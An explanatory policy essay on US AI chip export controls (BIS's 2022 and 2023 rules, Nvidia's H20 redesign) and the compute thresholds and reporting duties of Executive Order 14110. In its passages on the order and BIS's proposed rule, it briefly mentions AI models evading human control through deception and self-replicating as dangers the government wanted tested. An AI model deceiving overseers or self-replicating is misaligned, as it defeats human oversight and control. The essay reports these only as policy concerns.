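The rule quickly affected chip companies and their staff. CSIS's *A Seismic Shift* reported that at least 43 senior executives of Chinese chip companies were US citizens who might have to choose between their jobs and their citizenship. ASML reportedly told its American staff to stop serving customers in China while it studied the rule. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix, however, obtained one-year permissions to keep their factories in China running.

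The rule's limits on people applied narrowly to chipmaking. An American engineer needed a license to repair a foreign-made etching machine in an advanced Shanghai chip factory, but the same provision did not prevent that engineer from joining an ordinary Chinese internet company and helping it train a language model.

### The work BIS expected

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) forecast that the license requirements for advanced chips and computers would add 1,600 applications a year. It expected another five from the supercomputer end-use control. It expected the chipmaking provisions to add 50 for equipment, 25 for factory end uses and five for US persons. These total 1,685, and BIS gave an overall estimate of 1,700.

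About 95% of the expected work therefore came from looking up a chip's specifications. The forecast suggests that in 2022 BIS was not preparing to review data centers one by one, which it later did. The agency could still have considered supercomputers important while expecting only five applications a year, because few companies apply for a license they expect the government to refuse, and a seller who does not know about a supercomputer has no reason to apply.

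### What the rule left out

BIS's chip control covered physical deliveries to China. A Chinese company could still rent A100s in a data center in California or Singapore and use them from Shanghai, because no chip crossed the border. Unless it was on the Entity List, it could also open its own data center in Singapore, because the control depended on where the chips were going and not on where the buyer was headquartered. The supercomputer control likewise applied only to machines in China or on their way there.

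The rule did not control AI models either. BIS controlled some software, but only software for developing or producing the restricted chips and computers. A trained model runs on these chips but does not help make them, so the new entries did not require a company to get a license before sending a model's weights to China.

BIS did not limit training runs or count the operations anyone performed. A cluster of 5,000 A100s had the same legal status however long its owner ran it, and whether it was used to forecast the weather or train a chatbot.

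The rule imposed no duties on American developers unless they exported something. A company in San Francisco could buy 20,000 A100s and train any model it wanted without telling anyone. BIS could ask exporters for the records they had to keep, but the rule gave it no information about the American companies building the most capable models.

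## Why was the rule rewritten in October 2023?

BIS replaced its test for AI chips after only a year because Nvidia had found a legal way around it. Nvidia's A800 and H800 chips had slower links, but this made little difference to Chinese buyers. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, cited in Fierce Sensors' *Nvidia skirts latest US export rules with new GPUs*, Nvidia shipped hundreds of thousands of these chips to China. BIS released the new rule on October 17, 2023, and most of it took effect a month later.

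### What BIS learned in the first year

In the new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) wrote that some chips outside the 2022 limits could train AI models nearly as well as the chips it had restricted. It based this on public reporting, comments and intelligence.

The US government also worried that a buyer could link many small data center chips, each below the limit, to match the computing power of a cluster of restricted ones. The extra cost can be fairly small. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, later estimated that a training cluster built from B30As, a version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip meant for China, would cost only about 20% more than a cluster of top-end B300s with the same total processing speed and memory bandwidth.

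Chinese companies were also buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries and running them in data centers outside China. The 2022 rule generally allowed this.

BIS had received fewer license applications than the 1,700 a year it forecast in 2022, and it did not explain the shortfall. One likely reason is that companies could sell the A800 without a license, so they had little reason to apply for one to sell the A100.

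BIS received 43 public comments, sorted them into 78 topics and answered each topic. Many asked how to comply. One commenter pointed out that the 2022 rule counted operations per second without defining an operation, and that the industry had no consistent definition either. BIS agreed and worked out a formula with its technical advisory committee. It also dropped a catch-all phrase covering any other listed product as powerful as a 3A090 chip, and instead added a specific paragraph to each of nine control list entries.

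BIS refused to exempt computers that contain only one restricted chip. Commenters also wanted more time to prepare, and BIS gave them 30 days for most of the new provisions but defended the short notice it had given in 2022. It acknowledged that the controls might help Chinese suppliers and that some Chinese weapons do not need the most advanced chips.

When a commenter asked how to calculate the transfer rate, BIS wrongly replied that it was keeping the transfer-rate test in 3A090. The new text of 3A090 contains no such test, though a lower limit of 150 gigabytes per second remains in the entry for less powerful chips. The mistake lends some support to another commenter, who thought that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the 2022 rule.

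### Frontier AI enters the rule

Kendler had said in 2022 that the controls were not tied to a definition of AI. A year later, BIS explained them in terms of particular kinds of AI model. It wanted to restrict chips that could train "frontier AI models," and it warned of "large dual-use AI foundation models with capabilities of concern." A foundation model is one that developers can adapt to many tasks. BIS feared that China would use such models to design weapons of mass destruction, recognize targets, guide hypersonic missiles and carry out cyberattacks.

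Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo described the aim similarly. She said Nvidia could sell AI chips for commercial uses, but not the most powerful ones, which would let China "train their frontier models," according to ExecutiveGov's *Gina Raimondo on Permissible Sale of Nvidia’s AI Chips to China*.

With this purpose in mind, BIS lowered the limits to cover weaker chips that "a sufficiently well-resourced actor" could still use to train large AI systems. It also asked for comments on requirements for cloud providers whose customers train models above some compute threshold, and on technical limits that would keep exported chips out of large clusters.

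Still, the new language appears in BIS's explanations and questions, and 3A090 itself does not mention frontier models. The dangers BIS described were still military. When one commenter warned that unmonitored AI and supercomputers could fall into the wrong hands and threaten the whole world, BIS replied only, "BIS agrees." But as in 2022, its own reasons for the controls did not include accidents or AI escaping human control.

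### Total processing performance and performance density

BIS removed the transfer-rate test from 3A090, so a slow link could no longer exempt a fast chip. It kept the processing score almost unchanged, but gave it a name and a precise formula:

Total processing performance (TPP) = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bit length

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Manufacturers conventionally count this as two operations, so the formula includes a 2. The A100 can perform 156 trillion multiply-accumulates per second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992, the same as its score under the old rule. As before, a chip's score is the highest it reaches in any number format, excluding gains from sparsity.

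The second measure, performance density, is new. It is TPP divided by the area, in square millimeters, of the chip's logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. Only dies made with non-planar transistors count, which generally means the 16-nanometer generation and below. CSET says the area includes the small memories built into these dies but not separate memory stacks.

BIS needed the second measure, performance density, because lowering the TPP limit alone would have restricted discontinued data center chips and ordinary gaming chips, which it did not want to control. Performance density roughly indicates how advanced a chip is, since newer designs fit more processing power into each square millimeter.

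The density threshold also covers chips that a manufacturer has made smaller. If a company divides a chip with a TPP of 4,800 and an area of 800 square millimeters into three equal chips, each has a TPP of 1,600, but its density is still 6, which is high enough to require a license. If the company divides the chip into four, each piece has a TPP of 1,200 and falls outside the control. Mounting all four on one circuit board would bring them back under it, because CSET notes that BIS adds up the TPP of the chips on a board.

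The requirements for exports to China were as follows:

| Entry | TPP | Performance density | Data center chips | Other chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any | License | Notification |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 to under 4,800 | 5.92 or more | License | Not controlled |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Notification | Not controlled |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 to under 4,800 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Notification | Not controlled |

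"Data center chips" are those designed or marketed for data centers. When classifying a chip, BIS can consider the manufacturer's advertising as well as the hardware, so the control no longer depends on numbers alone. Exporters could send Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card with a TPP above 4,800, to China if they notified BIS.

BIS called the notification route License Exception Notified Advanced Computing. The exporter must have a written purchase order and notify BIS before the first shipment. BIS and other agencies then have 25 days to object. CSET fairly calls this an expedited license, because the government can still refuse. Exporters cannot use the route for military buyers. BIS expected 3,000 notifications a year and only 200 additional license applications, so it would mostly review sales of weaker chips and gaming cards.

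Contract chip factories cannot easily calculate TPP or density from a customer's design files, so they rely largely on what the customer tells them. BIS gave them a rougher check. If a product for a Chinese company will have more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the factory must investigate before shipping it.

### Where the buyer has its headquarters

The 2022 chip control applied to China and Macau. In October 2023, BIS extended it to all countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except those also in A:5 or A:6. Group D:1 lists countries that raise national security concerns for the United States, D:4 lists those that raise missile technology concerns, and D:5 lists those under a US arms embargo. CSET counted 43 additional countries, mostly in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia.

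BIS mainly wanted to stop buyers in these countries from passing chips on to China. It therefore said it would generally approve applications for countries outside D:5, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent company was headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country.

BIS also applied this headquarters test in the rest of the world, so an exporter needs a license to send a restricted chip to any country if it knows the receiving company has a Chinese parent. BIS said it wanted to prevent Chinese companies from setting up servers abroad to continue training their models. According to CSET, BIS had never before used a buyer's headquarters to prevent companies from circumventing a control.

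In CSET's examples, BIS would probably approve a sale of H100s to the Saudi subsidiary of OVHcloud, a French company, and refuse one to Alibaba's Saudi subsidiary. It would consider a sale to Tencent's German subsidiary case by case. BIS knew that ownership can be hard to trace, and asked for comments on whether exporters could get the information they needed. The new test also did not stop Chinese companies from renting chips from American cloud providers.

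The headquarters test did not at first cover chips that qualified for notification, so Nvidia could send RTX 4090s to a Baidu subsidiary in Vietnam without notifying the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). In April 2024, BIS (2024) split the exception in two and applied the notification version to companies headquartered in China or another D:5 country, wherever they operate.

### How Nvidia designed the H20

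Nvidia had new chips for China ready before the October 2023 rule took effect. On November 9, *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) reported that the company already had samples of three models, the H20, L20 and L2, and would start mass production within a month. The article described the chips as "perfectly straddling the line" on peak performance and density.

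The H20, the model for large data centers, uses the same die as the H100. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Preps More Hopper AI GPUs for Chinese Market* lists its speed as 296 trillion 16-bit operations per second with sparsity, which is 148 trillion without it. Its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368. Wccftech gives its density as 2.9, compared with 19.4 for the H100. The two densities are consistent, since both imply a die of about 816 square millimeters.

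| Limits for data center chips | H20 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | 2,368 | Below the limit |
| TPP of 1,600 or more and density of 5.92 or more | 2,368 and 2.9 | Density too low |
| TPP of 2,400 to under 4,800 and density of 1.6 to under 5.92 | 2,368 and 2.9 | TPP too low by 32 |
| TPP of 1,600 or more and density of 3.2 to under 5.92 | 2,368 and 2.9 | Density too low by 0.3 |

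The H20 is so close to the limits that Nvidia must have designed it around them. Its density is well above 1.6, so it avoids the third set of limits only because its TPP is 1.3% below 2,400. To avoid the fourth set as well, a chip with a TPP of almost 2,400 needs a die larger than about 750 square millimeters (2,400 ÷ 3.2). Nvidia kept the H100's large die and made it calculate much more slowly, so it could sell the H20 to most Chinese companies without a license or even a notification.

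With the transfer-rate test gone, Nvidia could also make the links between chips fast again. Guru3D's *NVIDIA Introduces New Product Line for China Adhering to US Export Regulations* gives the H20's NVLink speed as 900 gigabytes per second, compared with 400 for the A800. The new test did not measure memory either. The H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory, 16 more than the H100, and can read it at 4 terabytes per second.

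Memory matters most for inference, which means running a model after training. Take a model with 20 billion parameters at 16 bits each, so that its weights fill 40 gigabytes. To produce each token, a word or part of a word, the chip reads all the weights, which the H20 can do 100 times a second. The arithmetic takes about 40 billion operations per token, and the H20 is fast enough to do that 3,700 times a second. With a single user, it therefore spends nearly all its time waiting for memory, and a chip with more processing speed would be no quicker. (Serving many users at once makes better use of the arithmetic.)

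Patel and colleagues found that one of the new chips was over 20% faster than the H100 at language model inference. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* gives the same figure for the H20's peak output and attributes the advantage to memory.

The H20 was much worse for training, where processing speed matters more. Gupta (2024) puts it at three-quarters of the H100's performance, but its TPP is only 15% as high. A company would need about 134,000 H20s to match the peak speed of 20,000 H100s. Gupta notes that Tencent nonetheless said it had trained a language model, published in 2024, on H20s.

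That training may have broken a different part of the rules. The Institute for Progress's *The H20 Problem* argues that Tencent's facility was very likely a supercomputer under the 2022 definition, in which case the end-use control could have applied to the H20s.

### The trouble with fixed limits

Raimondo complained about these redesigns at a defense conference on December 2, 2023. She said that if a company redesigned a chip around a "cut line" so that it could still do AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day" (Martin, *‘We cannot let China get these chips’*, 2023). She also said that BIS's $200 million budget was too small. Nvidia replied that it was following the government's "clear guidelines" (Tom's Hardware, *US govt warns that sanctions swerving GPUs will fall under their control*, 2023). BIS had taken a year to restrict the A800, and it did not require licenses for the H20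 until 2025.

Gupta calls performance thresholds a deeply flawed "whack-a-mole approach". *Explaining all the US semiconductor export controls* compares a narrow limit to a ban on missiles in purple crates, which is easy to enforce but does nothing about missiles in green ones.

These criticisms fit the 2022 test better than the 2023 one. Companies will design products to fall just below any published limit, which is harmless if the redesign removes what the regulator was worried about. The A800 had the same processing speed as the A100, whereas the H20's had to be 85% lower than the H100's, so the 2023 test was much better at restricting training.

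The rule failed to restrict inference because BIS had focused on training and did not measure memory. Setting any technical limit in advance is difficult for the same reason: the regulator has to predict which features will matter. A limit on training compute shares this weakness, since a developer can compensate with better algorithms or more compute at inference.

A per-chip limit does not restrict how many chips a customer buys. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* estimates that roughly one million Nvidia GPUs legally reached China in 2024, most of them weakened to stay below the thresholds. The Institute for Progress later counted 1.3 million H20s on order, which would equal about 194,000 H100s in total processing performance.

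Raimondo wanted to give the industry a goal, that China should not get chips useful for advanced AI, instead of a numerical limit. Such a rule would be harder to design around, but exporters would have to guess which sales were legal. Commenters had already told BIS that companies confused by the 2022 rule might block legitimate trade to be safe. Numerical limits are still more practical for an export control if the agency has the staff to notice a chip like the H20 and the authority to change the limit quickly.

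## Did the chip rules shape the compute thresholds in Executive Order 14110?

The chip rules probably influenced Executive Order 14110 more through the people involved than through specific numbers. Biden signed the order on October 30, 2023, less than two weeks after BIS released its second set of chip rules. Parts of the order's definition of a computing cluster resemble BIS's wording. But the order's main threshold, 10²⁶ operations, doesn't appear in the chip rules, and researchers had suggested it in July 2023 for reasons unrelated to exports.

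### What companies had to report

In section 4.2 of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose two reporting duties. The first was for companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models." They had to tell the government about:

- any training under way or planned, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers
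- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they kept those weights secure
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous or unwanted behavior, and what the company had done to make the model safer

Until the government issued guidance on red-team tests, companies had to report any such tests they had run on four dangers: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

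The second duty required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and computing power.

The order defined a dual-use foundation model mainly by its abilities. Such a model has at least tens of billions of parameters, works across many contexts, and performs well (or could easily be modified to perform well) at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The examples included helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction and evading human control through deception. A company can't test a model for these abilities before training it, so Biden told the Commerce Department to set technical conditions that would decide who had to report. Until it did, the duties covered:

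- any model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, with more than 10²³ operations
- any cluster in a single data center whose machines had network links of over 100 gigabits per second and whose theoretical maximum capacity for training AI was 10²⁰ operations per second

The famous numbers were therefore placeholders, which Commerce was supposed to replace and then update regularly. (BIS proposed a reporting rule in 2024.)

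Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. Under the order, an American company could train and release a model of any size without permission, as long as it filed its reports, whereas a company that wanted to send an H100 to China needed a license that BIS would probably refuse.

Reaching the general threshold of 10²⁶ operations costs about 1,000 times as much as reaching the biological threshold of 10²³. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Clark (2024) estimated that 10²⁶ operations would cost about $69 million on rented H100s, assuming 8-bit arithmetic, 40% utilization and $2 per chip-hour, or $104 million after allowing for bugs and failed runs. By the same method, 10²³ operations cost about $104,000, which many university laboratories could afford. The general threshold thus limited the duty to a few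 rich companies, while the biological one covered much smaller developers because of what their models might help people make.

### How similar is the wording?

| | Chip rules | Executive Order 14110 |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | "Maximum theoretical compute capacity" of a supercomputer | "Theoretical maximum computing capacity" of a cluster |
| Operations | Integer, floating-point and other kinds, with a chip's speed multiplied by bit length | Integer or floating-point, with no adjustment for bit length |
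| Connections | 600 gigabytes per second or more to other chips (2022 only) | Over 100 gigabits, or 12.5 gigabytes, per second between machines |
| Location | Within 41,600 cubic feet | In a single data center |
| AI models | "Large dual-use AI foundation models" (2023 explanation) | "Dual-use foundation model" |

The order's definition of a computing cluster is its closest match to the chip rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2022 definition of a supercomputer had already combined theoretical capacity with a limit on physical space. However, export officials had long rated computers by theoretical speed, as in the older MTOPS metric (millions of theoretical operations per second), and engineers commonly do the same, so someone who had never read the 2022 rule could easily have written that part of the order.

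The differences are more informative. In its technical notes a year earlier, BIS had adjusted for bit length and excluded gains from sparsity. The order did neither, so reaching its threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second takes about 101,000 H100s at 16 bits, but only about 50,500 at 8 bits, or 25,300 if the advertised gains from sparsity also count. If the drafters had started from the entry for 3A090, they would presumably have kept both provisions.

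The order also differed in how it used network speed. In the 2022 rule, a transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second helped determine whether a single chip was powerful enough to control. The order used a figure 48 times lower, which describes fairly ordinary data center networking, to determine which machines belonged to one cluster. The machines had to be "transitively connected," so if one was linked to a second and the second to a third, all three counted together.

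The order's phrase "dual-use foundation model" is weak evidence that the 2022 chip rule influenced it, because the phrase does not occur in that rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used almost the same phrase in a rule of October 17, 2023, whose questions about cloud customers also mentioned thresholds of "parameter count, training compute, and/or training data." The White House could hardly have written so long an order in the two weeks that followed. BIS may have borrowed the phrase from a draft of the order, or both may have taken it from the same officials. Either way, the phrase is evidence that the two efforts were coordinated in the autumn of 2023.

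### Where did 10²⁶ come from?

A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP had appeared in print by July 2023, in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a paper on how governments might oversee the most capable models. The paper suggested two ways to use it. Regulators could presume that any foundation model trained with more compute might have dangerous capabilities, or they could exempt every model below the threshold so that small and academic developers would know the rules did not apply to them. The paper presented these as options rather than firm recommendations, but it listed several advantages of a compute threshold: it is simple and objective, developers know before training whether they will cross it, and a company that can spend about $100 million on compute can probably also afford to comply.

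None of those advantages concerns China or exports, but the people involved overlapped. The paper's two dozen authors included Kevin Wolf, the former BIS official who had analyzed the 2022 rule, and Teddy Collins (writing as Tantum Collins), whom Buchanan named as part of the White House group that believed in compute.

In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, presented to the Senate on September 19, 2023, Jeff Alstott proposed security requirements for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which he described as several times larger than any AI system yet made (Alstott 2023). He also proposed that owners report clusters of more than 10,000 advanced chips. Alstott worked at RAND, a research organization with close ties to the US government, and had previously served on the National Security Council. Six weeks later, Biden's order used the same threshold for models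 and included a reporting requirement for clusters.

RAND also helped with the order directly. In a letter to RAND published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz cited Politico's reporting that RAND staff had given the White House substantial written drafts, particularly for section 4. Cruz strongly opposed the order and wrote the letter as an accusation, but RAND's spokesperson also acknowledged a contribution, describing it more modestly as initial recommendations for some provisions.

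Cruz was wrong to write that the order captured all six of Alstott's recommendations. Alstott wanted independent assessments of frontier models and suggested that models found insufficiently safe could be held back, but the order only made companies report their own tests. The cluster thresholds also differ. Alstott's 10,000 H100s have a combined peak of about 10¹⁹ operations per second at 16 bits, a tenth of the order's 10²⁰, so the order's threshold was not simply a conversion of Alstott's.

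The best-documented link between the order and the chip controls is RAND's president, Jason Matheny. He was working at the White House in 2022, when Alan Estevez took charge of BIS. According to *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future*, White House officials soon began contacting Estevez, and Matheny and Tarun Chhabra met him over breakfast. By March 2023 Matheny was at RAND, and in *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (2023) he advised senators to consider requirements for tracking where high-performance AI hardware goes and what people use it for. A month later, in testimony published as RAND's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he listed cybersecurity requirements for leading AI labs and export controls on chips one after the other. He evidently saw controls abroad and oversight at home as parts of the same policy.

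Buchanan is a second link between the chip rules and the order. According to his host at CSIS (2024), he had belonged to the group behind the chip controls and later led AI initiatives from the office of the White House chief of staff. But no drafter appears to have publicly traced the 10²⁶ threshold to the chip rules, and there is a simpler explanation for it.

The size of the models that existed at the time can explain the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, with about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A threshold of 10²⁶ was five times higher, so it would cover the next generation of models but not existing ones. People who had that aim and knew how much compute existing models had used would probably choose a round power of ten just above the largest known model. KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* reports that the people who wrote such rules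 acknowledged the number was an imperfect starting point for separating existing models from the next generation.

The White House had already set the same threshold in words in July 2023, when it secured voluntary commitments from seven AI companies. Several of these applied only to models more powerful than any then available. The companies promised to test for biological and cyber risks, the effects of giving models tools, and self-replication, and to protect unreleased weights. Section 4.2 of the order requires companies to report on nearly all of this. The contents of the reports therefore probably came from the commitments, and the threshold of 10²⁶ operations replaced the comparison with existing models with a number that companies could calculate.

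These explanations are compatible, and none of them depends on the chip rules. *Frontier AI Regulation* could have made the same argument for the same number even if BIS had never created 3A090. The case for influence is stronger for the cluster threshold. The government could have learned about models without regulating hardware, and the duty to report clusters resembles what Matheny, who had been involved in chip policy, was asking for in March.

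### Why a chip limit and a training limit measure different things

The training compute of a model depends on four quantities:

training compute = speed of each chip × number of chips × time × utilization

The chip rules restrict only the speed of each chip and, since 2023, its performance density. The training threshold in Executive Order 14110 applies to the total number of operations, which is the product of the number of chips, their speed, their utilization and the time they run. A training run can therefore fall far below the order's threshold even if its chips are well over the export limit, or the reverse.

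A single H100 scores more than three times the 4,800 limit in 3A090. Running for a year at 40% utilization, it performs about 1.2 × 10²² operations, or about 1/8,000 of the order's threshold of 10²⁶. The H20 was slow enough to stay below the 2023 chip limits, yet 134,000 of them at the same utilization would reach the order's threshold in about 146 days.

The cluster threshold is a rate, like the chip limit, but for a whole data center:

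10²⁰ FLOP/s ÷ (989.5 × 10¹² FLOP/s per H100) ≈ 101,000 H100s

10²⁶ FLOP ÷ 10²⁰ FLOP/s = 10⁶ seconds ≈ 11.6 days

At a more realistic 40% of full speed, the run takes 29 days. That is short for a frontier model, so a developer could cross the training threshold with a much smaller cluster. The 20,000 H100s in the earlier example reach only a fifth of the cluster threshold, but they can complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in five months. Their owner would have to report the model but not the cluster. The owner of 101,000 H100s would have to report them even if it never used them for training, because the cluster threshold was based on capacity.

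The order's threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second was far above the level at which BIS had begun to treat a Chinese machine as a supercomputer. About 5,130 A100s reach the 2022 supercomputer limit, while reaching the order's threshold at 16 bits takes about 320,000. An owner can stay under either limit by spreading the chips out. Three data centers with 40,000 H100s each would all fall below 10²⁰, even counted at 8 bits, and the order did not add them together.

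The order's model threshold is a total of 100 septillion calculations, but KSL described it as 100 septillion calculations "each second," a rate that would take about 100 billion H100s.

### Is compute a good proxy for risk?

No model publicly known in October 2023 had crossed 10²⁶. The first were probably xAI's Grok 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, both released in February 2025. Epoch AI puts Grok 3 at between 4 and 5 × 10²⁶. Other models have very likely crossed since, but a full list is hard to give because companies seldom publish the figure. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) points out that most estimates for commercial models come from outsiders. This makes researchers' work harder and is also an argument for a reporting duty, since the developer knows the figure and the government could ask for it.

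The main objection to the threshold is that compute does not measure danger. *Data-Centric AI Governance* calls 10²⁶ arbitrary and argues that smaller models, trained on less data, can also set the state of the art. Better algorithms further weaken the link between compute and capability over time. For example, Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than the less capable GPT-4.5, because OpenAI put more of its effort into the later stages of training.

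*Frontier AI Regulation* had already conceded much of this. It argued that compute correlates with the breadth and depth of a model's capabilities, so it is useful for deciding which models to examine more closely. It also suggested lowering the threshold over time, using a formula based on new models' performance on standard tests. Biden's order left such changes to the Commerce Department. The biological threshold also addresses part of the objection, since it covers small models in a field where small models could be dangerous.

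A harder problem is that a developer can build on someone else's model. Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and publishes its weights. The company has stayed under the threshold, but another developer can add 2 × 10²⁵ operations of training and take the total above it. The order did not specify how to count operations in such cases. *Frontier AI Regulation* proposed minimal requirements for publishing models that used a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold, but this would extend the rules to many more developers, which the threshold was meant to avoid.

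Some critics had the opposite worry, that the rule would burden harmless models. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz asked, in remarks KSL quotes, what would happen if a cure for cancer needed a model of that size. This is a weak argument against the order, which would have let the developer carry on and file a report, though it would be a good one against a ban on large models. The reporting burden would become more serious as hardware got cheaper and more companies crossed a fixed threshold. Clark expected this to happen sooner in the European Union, which set its own threshold at 10²⁵.

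The alternative to a compute threshold is to test what models can do. In 2026, the Trump administration took this approach with an executive order that established a classified benchmarking process, run by the Treasury Department and the National Security Agency, to decide which models count as "covered frontier models." According to The Blaze, developers may then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for 30 days before anyone else outside the company. Testing measures danger more directly than compute does, but it requires a model to test. A regulator that wants to know whether a company is protecting its weights during training needs an earlier signal, and the planned amount of compute is the best one proposed so far.

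### Revocation in January 2025

Executive orders are easy to undo, and the Federation of American Scientists warned in *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* that the next administration might overturn the reporting requirements or that a court might strike down this use of the Defense Production Act. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. xAI released Grok 3 four weeks later. Training on that scale takes months, so xAI must have done much of it while the reporting requirement was in force.

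Days after the revocation, Trump signed a new order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. The House Science Committee (2026) describes the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan as the response to that order.

The order's compute threshold lasted a little longer in export controls. A week before Trump took office, BIS had issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a license to export the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). This brought a threshold from proposals for domestic safety rules into the export control system that had produced 3A090. Trump did not cancel the rule when he revoked the order, and Reason's *Trump Is Repeating Biden's AI Mistakes* criticized him for reversing Biden's cautious approach to AI at home while allowing Biden's export controls to take effect.

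## How did an export control agency come to oversee AI computing power?

Executive Order 14110 required AI developers to report to the Secretary of Commerce, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) collected the reports. BIS was already controlling AI chips, which partly explains its role, but export control law gave it no power to question an American company about a model trained in the United States. That power came from the Defense Production Act of 1950, under which BIS already ran compulsory surveys of American industry.

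### What BIS had by 2023

GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) describes the two older branches of BIS. Export Administration writes the rules and reviews license applications. Export Enforcement has special agents with police powers, and it checks on foreign buyers before and after shipments. Since fiscal year 2022, BIS has also had an office that looks for risks from foreign technology in American communications networks and products, such as Chinese software in internet-connected cars.

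In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Congress told BIS to work with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State to identify and control "emerging and foundational" technologies essential to national security. BIS told GAO that the act also let it regulate certain activities of Americans anywhere in the world, even when they export nothing, and expanded its agents' powers to search at the border and work undercover. These powers are all meant to keep technology or help from foreign parties.

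BIS had experience writing legal definitions based on what a chip can do. According to GAO's 2024 report on the chip rules, BIS began work on them in spring 2022, after the National Security Council sent it information in January. BIS borrowed semiconductor experts from the Energy Department and consulted its Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee, which has members from industry and government. Commerce alone wrote the drafts, and seven departments reviewed them. Defense, Energy and State also share in Commerce's decisions on licenses and the Entity List. The Treasury joins the Entity List discussions without a vote, and the Justice Department prosecutes criminal cases.

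BIS had less practice handling individual chip sales than its forecasts implied. It expected 3,000 notifications a year under the exception it created in October 2023 for gaming cards and weaker data center chips, but it had received 66 by the time of GAO's 2024 report.

Separately from its export control work, BIS conducts compulsory surveys for the Defense Department, NASA and others, asking companies about their staff, finances, production and supply chains. Its authority to do so comes from the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand reports, inspect a company's books and take sworn testimony. An earlier executive order had delegated these powers to the Commerce Department, which delegated them to BIS.

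### The first requests and the proposed rule

In the order, Biden named the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, to write guidance on testing AI models. For the compulsory reports, he named only the Secretary of Commerce, without specifying an agency. BIS already held the department's survey powers, so it would have been the natural choice even if it had never controlled chip exports.

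On January 26, 2024, two days before Biden's deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. That September it proposed a rule (Federal Register, 2024) that would have made the one-time survey a recurring requirement. Thea Kendler, who had answered the public's questions about the chip controls in 2022, signed the proposal.

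Suppose a company planned to start a training run above 10²⁶ operations on September 1. By April 15, four and a half months before the run, it would have had to email BIS about all activities above the thresholds that it planned to carry out before October 15. BIS would then have sent questions on the subjects listed in Biden's order, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. Even if the company never trained another model of that size, it would have had to confirm to BIS for seven more quarters that it had not done so.

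BIS kept the main numbers in Biden's order but changed several of the conditions around them:

| | Executive Order 14110 | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| General models | Any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations |
| Biological models | More than 10²³ operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster capacity | 10²⁰ operations per second | More than 10²⁰ operations per second, without sparsity |
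| Network links in a cluster | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Location of a cluster | A single data center | Not specified |

BIS did not explain why it tripled the network speed or moved biological models elsewhere. It may have raised the speed to leave out machines with ordinary data center connections, since operators building AI clusters from H100s were already using faster ones. Moving biological models let BIS certify that the rule would spare small organizations, which would have been hard with a threshold that many university laboratories could afford to cross.

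Biden's order did not say whether to include sparsity, which Nvidia's advertised speeds assume. BIS excluded it and specified that each multiply-accumulate counts as two operations. Both conventions were in its October 2023 chip rule. They are the clearest technical link between the chip controls and the reporting duty, though BIS applied them to reporting almost a year after the order and described the second as standard in the industry. BIS did not carry over the chip controls' adjustment for bit length, which is the core of total processing performance.

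The change from models to training runs would have mattered for developers who build on each other's work. If two companies' runs crossed the threshold only when added together, apparently neither company would have had to report. The new wording on clusters was broader. It dropped the single-building condition, so BIS might have counted several data centers as one cluster if the connections between them were fast enough.

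BIS thought at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and possibly none. It put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours each for 15 companies. That is small for a company spending $100 million on a training run. Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, still objected to using compute thresholds (Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*).

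The reasons BIS gave had to fit the Defense Production Act. It argued that American arms makers would need access to powerful AI models, and that the government therefore had to know who was building them and whether they were reliable and secure. BIS also mentioned possible "dangerous accidents," which it had not done when it explained the chip controls, but it meant accidents caused by unreliable models in military products. It asked about self-replication, as Biden had instructed, partly to prepare the defense industry for enemies who might use self-replicating models.

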